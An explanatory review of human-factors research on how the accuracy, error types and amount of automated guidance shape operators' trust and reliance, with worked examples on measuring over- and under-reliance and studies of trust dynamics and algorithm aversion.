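# How the quality and quantity of automated guidance affect operators' trust

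## What do trust, reliance and guidance mean, and how are they measured?

People who run ships, aircraft, hospitals and factories make many of their decisions with advice from machines. A cockpit computer warns of another aircraft, a program marks a shadow on an X-ray, an alarm signals rising pressure in a tank, and an AI model answers a question about a contract. The person advised is usually still responsible for the outcome and has to decide whether to act on the advice. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have examined that decision since the 1970s. AI researchers began studying it more recently and often use different terms for the same concepts.

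A ship's officer is on watch at night when a collision-avoidance system, which tracks nearby vessels, recommends a turn to starboard. The officer can see the other ship's lights and thinks it will pass clear. The recommendation is guidance, which means any alarm, recommendation, answer or explanation that a system gives to support a decision. The system is the aid, and the officer, who is responsible for the decision, is the operator. The officer could make the mistake of turning when the aid is wrong, which may put the ship in new danger, or of holding course when the aid is right, which may lead to a collision.

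### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Other writers had defined it as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See thought those definitions mixed trust up with everything else that affects behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the act of following the guidance. Reliance may not match trust, because workload, self-confidence and shortage of time can also affect what a person does. If the aid advises a turn to starboard, a ship's officer may trust it and still hold course because there is a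 sandbank on that side, or distrust it and turn because company rules require it.

The evidence supports treating trust and dependence as separate. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how often the aid was right, higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but used it anyway because nobody else was available to ask at two in the morning.

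The usual names for the two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). In a single decision, misuse (over-reliance) means following guidance that is wrong, and disuse (under-reliance) means rejecting guidance that is right. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises as imposing automation without regard to the people it affects. Abuse is a failing of managers and designers more than of operators.

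Appropriate reliance means following guidance that is right and overriding guidance that is wrong. With alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance on silence means not checking when it stays quiet. Many papers call reliance on silence simply "reliance".

Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. They also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust reflects differences in capability, so an officer who trusts a poor aid and an excellent one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or modes. For example, the officer might trust the aid's tracking of large ships but doubt its tracking of fishing boats.

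The officer's decision on the bridge requires discrimination, the ability to tell an aid's right answers from its wrong ones, as well as overall calibration. Suppose the officer knows that the aid is right in 75% of cases and trusts it to that degree. The officer still cannot tell whether tonight's recommendation is right without information that differs from case to case, such as the lights of the other ship.

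### Quality and quantity of guidance

The quality of guidance has several parts. One is accuracy, the share of cases in which the guidance is right, which the human-factors literature calls reliability. Another is the kind of error the aid makes. Of two equally accurate aids, one may warn of collisions that would never happen while the other misses real ones. Any reasons the aid gives also matter, and they can be sound or unsound whether or not its advice is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes work on "imperfect" explanations, in which a correct prediction comes with a faulty explanation or a wrong prediction with a plausible one.

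The quantity of guidance can change while its accuracy stays fixed. One kind of quantity is the degree of automation, or how much of the job the aid does. A collision-avoidance aid might only plot the tracks of other ships, or recommend a turn, or steer the ship itself. Another is how often the aid sounds an alert, which it might do for every vessel within five miles or only for those on a collision course. A third is how much information it shows. It might show only an arrow, or also list the speeds, distances and rules behind the arrow, which could help the officer form a mental model, an internal picture of how the aid works. A designer can increase any of these without changing the others, so a finding about "more guidance" is hard to interpret without knowing which one increased.

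### What researchers measure

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and a common one is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for present-day AI in 2025 and produced a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. According to the review, a high or low score alone cannot show good judgment, because judgment depends on whether trust responds to evidence and whether the action fits the risk.

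Some questionnaires also combine different steps in Lee and See's chain. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used a ten-item adaptation of another trust questionnaire, with answers on a five-point scale. One item is about whether respondents can predict the system's behaviour (a belief), another about whether they usually trust automated systems (a personal trait), and a third about whether they are inclined to delegate decisions to the system (an intention). A single total from such items would be hard to interpret. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that the trait, a general propensity to trust, does not predict who will rely on an AI's help.

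Operators' self-reports may not match their behaviour, even with simple alerts. In an experiment on binary alerts, *Responses to alerts and subjective reports* found that participants responded faster and more strongly to the more informative alerts, but did not report that these reduced their workload more than the less informative ones did.

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the aid's answer. But people often agree with an aid they have ignored. If the officer decided to turn before looking at the screen, the turn is not evidence of reliance.

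To get round this, many experiments have participants answer alone, see the aid's answer, and then answer again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which participants switch to the aid's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers measure the shift rate, which is how far participants move toward the aid's answer as a fraction of the initial gap. Someone who forecasts a price of 100, sees advice of 110 and settles on 108 has a shift rate of 0.8.

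Switching to the aid's answer can be a good or bad decision, so a more refined measure accounts for who was right at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two ratios used for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the aid's answer when they were first wrong and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were first right and the aid was wrong. Ideally, both equal 1. Neither ratio includes cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start.

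Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out two drawbacks of the two-step method. People may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, and in many real settings people don't decide before they see the advice. The ship's officer, for example, sees the track and the recommendation together.

Economists also measure the most people will pay for advice, using a method that discourages them from misstating the amount. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked 311 students in Osaka to forecast share prices and then state the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, for someone else's forecasts. The computer drew a price at random for each question. A student whose stated maximum was at least that high received the advice and paid the drawn price. Students had nothing to gain by misstating their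 maximum, because it determined whether they bought the advice but not the price they paid.

The students offered an average of 4.97 points for an algorithm's forecasts, 4.21 for those of professional analysts and 3.02 for those of fellow students. The algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three, and buyers would have made a loss on average if they had paid anything for them. The amount a student offered was not significantly related to how far that student then moved towards the advice. Willingness to pay seems to measure what people expect from a source and, like a questionnaire, it is not a substitute for observing their behaviour.

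It does have one advantage over trust questionnaires. In a simple enough task, the experimenter can calculate what the guidance is worth and so tell whether people overvalue or undervalue it. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), 207 people faced a possible loss of $20 and could protect themselves for $5. If the chance of loss is 20%, going unprotected costs $4 on average. A perfect warning lets a person pay the $5 only when the loss is coming, at an average cost of $1, so the warning is worth $3 to someone indifferent to risk. An imperfect warning is worth less, by an amount that can be calculated from its error rates. Compared with these calculated values, participants overpaid for poor signals and underpaid for good ones.

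### Two people with the same score

None of these measures shows directly whether operators follow the right advice and reject the wrong. For that, Schoeffer and colleagues sort every decision by two facts, whether the aid was right and whether the person followed it. The result is a four-way split:

- correct adherence: following right guidance;
- harmful adherence: following wrong guidance;
- corrective override: rejecting wrong guidance;
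- harmful override: rejecting right guidance.

In a task with only two possible answers, correct adherence and corrective override lead to right decisions, and the other two lead to wrong ones. The share of decisions that are right is the accuracy of the person and aid together, often called team accuracy.

Suppose the aid is right in 75 of 100 cases. Ana follows every answer. Ben follows 60 of the 75 right answers and overrides 15 of the 25 wrong ones.

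| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 75 | 60 |
| Harmful adherence | 25 | 10 |
| Corrective override | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful override | 0 | 15 |
| Right decisions | 75 | 75 |

Ana and Ben both score 75, so an experiment that measured only team accuracy would find no difference between them. The aid would score the same without Ana. Ben follows the aid 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so he has some ability to tell the difference, but his score is no higher than the aid's because he also rejects 15 of its correct answers.

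The difference shows when the aid's accuracy changes. If accuracy falls to 60% and both people keep their habits, Ana scores 60, while Ben scores 72, with 48 from following right answers and 24 from overriding wrong ones. If accuracy rises to 90%, Ana scores 90 and Ben only 78. To improve, Ana needs a way to notice the aid's errors, and Ben needs to reject less of its correct advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show how to separate the amount of reliance from its quality. Ben followed the aid in 70 cases out of 100. Someone who followed it in 70 cases chosen at random would expect 52.5 right decisions from following and 7.5 from overriding, or 60 in all. Ben made 75 right decisions, 15 more than that, because he could partly tell when the aid was wrong. Still following it 70 times, he could have scored anything from 45, if all 30 of his overrides had been mistakes, to 95, if they had corrected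 all 25 of the aid's wrong answers and rejected only five right ones.

That ceiling of 95 is a calculated maximum, and operators may be unable to reach it if nothing on the screen or out of the window helps them tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore uses an easier benchmark, the score of an ideal reasoner who follows the aid as often as the real person does and makes the best use of the available information. A score below that benchmark suggests that the person is poor at telling good advice from bad. If an ideal reasoner who could choose how often to follow the aid would score higher than the benchmark, the difference comes from the person relying on the aid too much or too little.

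When a person cannot tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, and the aid is right more than half the time, following every answer is the best available policy because each additional answer followed raises the expected score. Ana's habit is therefore more reasonable than it looks, although it will produce harmful adherence in a quarter of cases. Those cases can fairly be described as over-reliance, but they do not show that she has reasoned badly. Counting them this way also treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not on a ship's bridge.

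Measuring how people respond to right and wrong advice separately can help explain a change in accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with help from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Team accuracy was 61.8% among people who saw only the AI's verdict and 66.9% among people who saw the most detailed version of its advice. The people with the detailed version followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Most of the difference was that they agreed with the AI more, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right but doesn't show better judgment. Both groups did worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI, because across the experiment people overrode right advice more than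 twice as many times as they overrode wrong advice.

As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* concludes, a test of how well operators catch an AI's errors must also measure whether they leave its correct output alone, because a person who rejects everything catches every error.

### How studies mix the terms

Published research does not keep to these distinctions. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments on appropriate reliance published since 2018, found 729 results, and kept the 22 that measured it by behaviour. They excluded several studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. They found that researchers use "appropriate reliance" interchangeably with "appropriate trust", and often do not distinguish it from reliance in general. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, since a person can report high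 trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Even among the 22 studies, there was little consensus on which measures to use. Sixteen studies reported decision accuracy, thirteen over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The review attributes this variation to three competing views of appropriate reliance, under which the same event can have different names. For example, a person may first answer wrongly, then see correct advice and switch to it. Under the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision, this is appropriate reliance. Under the "appropriateness" view, which compares first and final answers, it is correct AI reliance. Under the "dominance" view, which concerns how much the technology sways people for good or ill,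 it is beneficial over-reliance.

Suppose a person and an aid independently make the same mistake, and the person keeps their answer. This counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, even though the aid didn't change the answer, but is excluded under the appropriateness view. Schoeffer and colleagues use over-reliance in another sense, to mean following the aid more often than it is right. By that standard Ben under-relies, because he followed 70 answers from an aid that gave 75 right ones, even though ten of the answers he followed were wrong. One therefore has to check what each study counted before comparing rates of over-reliance across studies.

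The evidence is also narrow because 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated aid instead of a working AI system. Most measured one-off interactions, which are very different from an officer standing watch with the same aid for three years.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The four-way split requires someone to know whether the guidance was right. In a laboratory, the experimenter usually knows. Mishra and colleagues had to rely on the judgment of three independent car experts because a "reasonable" price cannot be looked up. The problem is worse at sea, because if the officer turns and no collision follows, no one can tell from the outcome whether holding course would have been safe.

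AI models often give guidance on questions that have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed the existing measures mostly on classification tasks, where one answer is right and people either accept or reject the advice, whereas generative AI output often has no single correct version and people can adopt part of it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice. When two thoughtful people could reasonably decide differently, "following wrong guidance" has no clear meaning.

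*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes asking over what range of circumstances a recommendation holds up. Its "reliance certificate" puts a choice between two options to a language model many times. It first repeats the same question, then rewords it or swaps the order of the options, then adds details that make the situation more specific, and finally moves to broader or related situations. A recommendation that flips under repetition or rewording gets no warrant. One that survives those tests but flips when details change gets conditional warrant, one that fails only in the wider situations gets basic warrant, and one that never flips gets strong warrant.

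Vardi and Sedoc tested the scheme on 100 choices across 22 topics. For all seven models they examined, independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that had stronger certificates, and the link was statistically significant for six. The certificate also added information beyond the model's stated confidence. An operator could use it to discard advice that depends on the order of the options. But a stable recommendation can still be wrong, because a model with a consistent bias would pass every test. Human agreement is also only indirect evidence of correctness, since people and the model can all make the same mistake.

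## Does trust follow how often the guidance is right?

On average, people trust automation more when it works better. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 164 comparisons of trust under different conditions, drawn from 30 studies. Features of the automation shifted trust by about half a standard deviation (0.53), and characteristics of the people using it by almost as much (0.49). The gap was wider in 16 studies that reported correlations, where trust had a correlation of 0.41 with features of the automation and 0.16 with characteristics of the people. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in trust, and accuracy is only one of the features behind it, so trust can vary considerably for reasons other than accuracy.

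### When is a poor aid worse than none?

The best-known estimate of how accurate an aid must be comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 pooled 35 comparisons between people doing a task with an imperfect aid and people doing it without one. Aids that were right less than about 70% of the time tended to leave people worse off than having no aid.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached the figure. Wickens and Dixon used only studies in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of accuracy scored 2 or −2. They then fitted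 a straight line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Scoring by statistical significance has a drawback, because the same amount of harm can count as −1 in a large study and 0 in a small one. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which do not depend on the number of participants. They also dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison without the aid. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the fitted line was

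*d* = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64,

where *d* is the benefit of the aid in standard deviations. The benefit is zero at an accuracy of 65%, close to the original figure. But when Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times, the crossing point ranged from 39% to 72%.

The evidence that poor aids do harm is also thin. In the re-analysis, all the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, in which people flew simulated aircraft or drones and used the aid for a secondary task. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. In another of the re-analyzed studies, people searching a display for targets did far better with an aid that was right only 67% of the time. An aid of about the same accuracy made almost no difference to certified air traffic controllers.

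There is a simple reason to expect the crossing point to vary. Suppose a person is right in a share *H* of cases when working alone, and the aid is right in a share *A*. If the person follows the aid in a share *f* of cases picked at random, the two together are right in

*f* × *A* + (1 − *f*) × *H*

of cases. The gain over working alone is *f* × (*A* − *H*), which is positive only if the aid is more accurate than the person. An aid that is right 70% of the time would help a trainee who is right 60% of the time and harm an expert who is right 85% of the time. People who can tell which recommendations to follow will do better than this formula predicts, and may gain even from an aid that is less accurate than they are.

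Workload can move the crossing point in either direction. A ship's officer who is also handling the radio judges other ships' courses less well, so a mediocre aid becomes more useful. But the officer also has less time to check the aid's recommendations, so more of its errors get through. Checking takes attention, and poor aids need more checking. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled studies that recorded whether people verified an aid's output. People followed alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms were true, and relied on silences without checking more often when a larger share of the silences were correct. When the aid performed worse, they checked more.

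A poor aid can also slow people down. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes into two categories with advice that was right 82% of the time, advice that was right 50% of the time, or no advice. They answered significantly faster with no advice than with the 50% advice, which was no better than guessing but still had to be read or ignored. The 82% advice did not make them significantly faster than no advice.

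### Learning from one case at a time

Operators often have no reliable figure for an aid's accuracy and must learn it from experience. In 1992 Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rate their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly and dropped sharply on the two trials in which it failed. Because the pump failed only twice, the study offers little evidence of how people react to an aid that is often wrong.

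Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used aids that failed much more often. The aids were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then had to pick out the ones they had seen from pairs of similar images. In each of 40 trials, a participant chose an image, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and then rated trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

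| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. At that rate, trust would rise overall only if the aid was right more than about three times out of four. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The size of each rise or fall in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups with less accurate aids ended with lower trust because their aids failed more often.

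Researchers often describe the stronger reaction to failures as a bias, but someone keeping a sensible running average would react in the same way. Under a standard model of learning called the delta rule, a person updates an estimate of the aid's accuracy after every case:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the old estimate is 0.80 and the learning rate is 0.1. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.82, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.72. The wrong answer moves it four times as far because it was more surprising. So the three-to-one ratio in Yang and colleagues' experiment is not, on its own, evidence that people give an aid's errors too much weight.

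Other details are harder to explain this way. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to its wrong answer but by only 3.7 if they kept their own, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. An officer would be unwise to forgive a bad recommendation merely because it caused no harm that time. Participants' trust also rose more when the aid was right and they had been wrong themselves (1.9 points against 1.2), so it depended partly on their own performance.

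Operators' trust depends more on an aid's recent performance than on its older record. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), participants classified ships on a map with an aid's help. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right. In one experiment, the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, without warning. Participants' estimates moved towards the true accuracy, but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The estimates also depended heavily on whether the aid had been right about the last ship.

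The delta rule has a single learning rate, so it cannot easily account for both the strong reaction to the latest case and the slow adjustment over dozens of cases. A version with two rates fits better. It assumes that a person keeps a slow-moving estimate and a fast-moving one, normally uses the slow one, and switches to the fast one when the two differ greatly. This model gave the best overall fit in seven of eight groups, 240 people in all, who did the ship task under different patterns of accuracy. However, individuals varied a great deal. Among people for whom one model clearly fitted best, the share whose estimates showed no learning ranged from 7% to 47%, depending on the group.

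People also tend to underestimate an aid's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues review several experiments that found this, including a simulated warehouse task in which the aid was right 75% of the time. Participants underestimated its accuracy even when the experimenters had told them the correct figure. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they give each error a lot of weight.

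Even an operator who kept perfect records would need many cases to learn an aid's accuracy. An aid that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 cases right, which would make it look at least 90% accurate. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates depend on how much experience they have had with an aid and how noticeable its errors are. It separates calibration (whether estimates match actual accuracy) from sensitivity (whether estimates rise and fall with accuracy). An officer who correctly ranks one ship's aid above another's but rates both too low is sensitive but not calibrated.

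People may also fail to track the accuracy of each aid separately. When Zhang and colleagues gave students one aid at a time, the aid's overall accuracy clearly affected their performance. When aids of different accuracy appeared in random order, overall accuracy had less effect, and whether the particular piece of advice was right mattered more.

### When accuracy changes without warning

An aid's accuracy can change during use, even though the screen may look the same. For example, a ship's sensors may work less well in heavy rain, and a program trained on one kind of traffic may do badly with another.

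Hutchinson and colleagues tested the effect of a temporary drop in an aid's accuracy. The aid was right 90% of the time for the first 40 ships, 70%, 50% or 30% of the time for the next 40, and 90% again for the last 80. Participants were told at the start that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past, but nobody told them about the drop or the recovery. The drop lowered their later estimates of the aid's accuracy. This is reasonable up to a point, since accuracy that has dropped once for no visible reason may drop again.

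*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) compared aids that got better with aids that got worse. Participants saw a grid of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and had to decide which colour was more common. An aid recommended an answer before they saw the grid. They made 300 decisions in six blocks. For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% in the first block to 100% in the last, and for 45 people it fell from 100% to 50%.

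Trust fell both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid got better. The decline was delayed when the aid got worse, but when it got better, trust kept falling even as the aid approached perfection. A further experiment used an aid that started at 70% accuracy, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after experience with a very poor aid, and that designers should wait until an aid is accurate enough before giving it to users.

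A bad first impression may not be the whole explanation. Participants received no feedback, so they could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they thought they saw. If a person judges correctly in a share *H* of cases and the aid in a share *A*, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in

*A* × *H* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *H*)

of cases. Someone who is right 60% of the time would agree with a useless 50% aid in half the cases, and with a perfect aid in only 60%. The aid could go from guessing to perfection while the rate of agreement rose by just ten percentage points. For someone who is right 80% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 80%, which is much easier to notice. Rittenberg and colleagues did find that trust responded more to accuracy when people were more confident in their own ability. That fits this account if the confident people were also the more skilled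 ones.

In the group whose aid improved from 50%, the share of correct decisions rose as the aid got better, even though their trust fell, so they must have been using some of its advice. The experiment cannot show how much, because it did not record their judgements before they saw the recommendation.

Silent loss of accuracy is the more dangerous change, because the operator still acts on trust formed when the aid was more accurate. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, the operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy takes about 14 cases to move halfway to the new value. That many cases can pass quickly for someone classifying ships on a screen with instant feedback, but could take months for an officer who rarely finds out whether a recommendation was right. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, found that people's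 reports of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the outcome probabilities would predict.

### Is the choice a contest between trust and self-confidence?

An officer's trust in an aid might matter less than how that trust compares with their confidence in their own judgement. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when their self-confidence is greater. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that this idea has some support where people can switch automation on and off. A small body of research suggests that trust and self-confidence together influence the decision to switch it on, while accuracy and task difficulty do not.

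The rule would work well if people correctly compared their own accuracy with the aid's. For example, a person might be right in 80 of 100 cases alone and have an aid that is right in 90. If they knew both figures, they would follow the aid every time and get 90 right, but if they thought their own accuracy was 95%, they would ignore the aid and get 80 right.

Many people follow an aid only some of the time. If this person follows it in 70 of 100 cases, chosen at random, and decides alone in the other 30, the expected score is 63 + 24, or 87, compared with 80 for working alone and 90 for always following the aid. Following it in a random 90 cases, to match its accuracy, gives 89. The score falls short of 90 because the person has only an 80% chance of being right in each case decided alone, while the aid has a 90% chance.

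To beat the aid's score of 90 out of 100, the person has to choose well when to override it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the person and the aid make their errors independently. The aid will be wrong in 10 cases, and the person will be right in 8 of them. The person will be wrong in 20 cases, and the aid will be right in 18 of them. They will therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the person will be right in only 8 of those, or 31%. A person who overrode the aid in only those 8 cases would score 98. But overriding improves the score only if more than half of the overrides are correct, so the person needs some sign that the aid is likely to be wrong in a particular case, beyond feeling fairly sure of their own answer.

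Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested almost exactly this situation. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors. They used the lengths of vertical bars in a picture to decide whether to pass or reject each product. Half the products were faulty. The aid showed a red or green cue one second after each picture. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery.

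Wiczorek and Meyer adjusted the pictures so that people would perform better than an aid whose cues were right 70% of the time and worse than one whose cues were right 90% of the time. Each student worked with only one aid. Students first practised the task, did 60 trials alone, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They then did 80 practice trials with the aid, rated their trust in it, and did 200 more trials with it. During practice, all students learned after each decision whether they had been right, but in the main trials only half did.

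The experiment measured performance by sensitivity (*d′*), which is how well someone tells faulty products from good ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The percentages of correct decisions below are approximate conversions from *d′* that assume half the products are faulty and there is no such bias.

| | *d′* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
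| Students with better aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with better aid, feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Poorer aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with poorer aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Students with poorer aid, feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students had done alone. Their score was about what they would have got by copying the aid on a random 30% of cases and using their own judgement on the rest. With feedback, students followed the better aid more and came close to the accuracy they would have had by copying it every time. Students with the poorer aid would have done best to ignore it, but they gave it some weight and did worse than students had done alone. Feedback did not help them. The poorer aid's accuracy was right at Wickens and Dixon's 70% threshold, and it lowered performance here because these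 students were already right more than 80% of the time on their own.

The ratings do not support the hypothesis that people rely on an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Students' average confidence in their own decisions was 3.48, and their average trust in the better aid after practice was 3.35. The difference was not significant, although the aid was clearly more accurate than they were. The students may have been overconfident or trusted the aid too little, which might explain why they underused it. But trust in the poorer aid was only 2.53, well below confidence, so under the hypothesis those students should have worked alone. Confidence also had no correlation with how much students followed an aid's cues or with how well they did.

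Students who trusted their aid more after practice were more inclined to let a product pass when the cue was green (a correlation of 0.31) and performed better with the aid's help (0.32). Trust did not predict how they responded to red cues. These correlations combine both groups of students, and those with the better aid had higher trust and better results, so part of the link may reflect which aid a student had.

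Feedback changed what students did but did not significantly change how much they trusted the aid. Average trust in the better aid was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without, although the paper's abstract describes trust as rising with feedback. Feedback may have worked by showing students what happened when they overrode the aid, which would help with a good aid because most overrides are mistakes.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the task as teamwork, and so feel they should contribute something even when the aid is better and make some use of an aid they have been given even when it is worse. This would explain both errors in the experiment, but the experiment did not test it. A future experiment could do so by changing who is responsible for the decision while keeping the aid the same.

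People under-use good aids in other tasks too. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a *d′* of 3, or about 93% correct answers. The aid displayed how certain each answer was, which should have made it easier to choose when to follow it. Performance was still close to that of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled for combining two opinions. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

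### Does it matter who gives the advice?

That comparison with human pairs suggests that people may hold machine advice to a different standard. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named the effect algorithm aversion. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, either their own or another participant's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

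Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, received a number as advice and then revised their estimate. Some were told that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the number was the same, so the quality of the advice was constant. On average, participants moved further towards the number when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

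The two findings are less contradictory than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants judged the algorithm by its label and had not seen it make mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen an algorithm err. People may expect a lot of an algorithm at first and then be especially disappointed by its errors, which is also the explanation given for why they underestimate an aid's accuracy. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm also depended on the alternative, weakening when people chose between its estimate and their own.

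Expertise can reverse the preference. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An experienced ship's officer may therefore react differently from the students and online workers in most of these experiments.

High expectations can also be costly. In an experiment in Osaka, students bid the most for an algorithm's share-price forecasts, which were the worst on offer. The sources differed in quality as well as in name, so the experiment shows a mistaken expectation more than the effect of the label alone.

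People also discount advice from other people, so low use of machine advice is not always a reaction to machines. Wiczorek and Meyer cite research on human advisers in which even novices took no more than 40% of the advice they received. Experts took about 20% of novices' advice, perhaps because rejecting all of it would have seemed rude. The Tel Aviv students similarly under-used their good aid and gave the poor one more weight than it deserved. To attribute such behaviour to algorithm aversion, researchers would need a comparison group that received the same advice, with the same record of errors, from a person.

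## Do some mistakes cost more trust than others?

Operators' trust may depend on what kind of mistakes an aid makes as well as how often it makes them. The aid may give false warnings or miss real dangers, and it may fail on cases that are hard for anyone or on cases that a ship's officer finds obvious. An operator who knows which mistakes an aid tends to make can work out when to follow it, and experiments have tested how well people do this.

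### Hits, misses and false alarms

In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, each case has one of four outcomes. A hit is an alarm when there is a hazard, and a miss is silence when there is one. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no hazard, and a correct rejection is silence when there is none.

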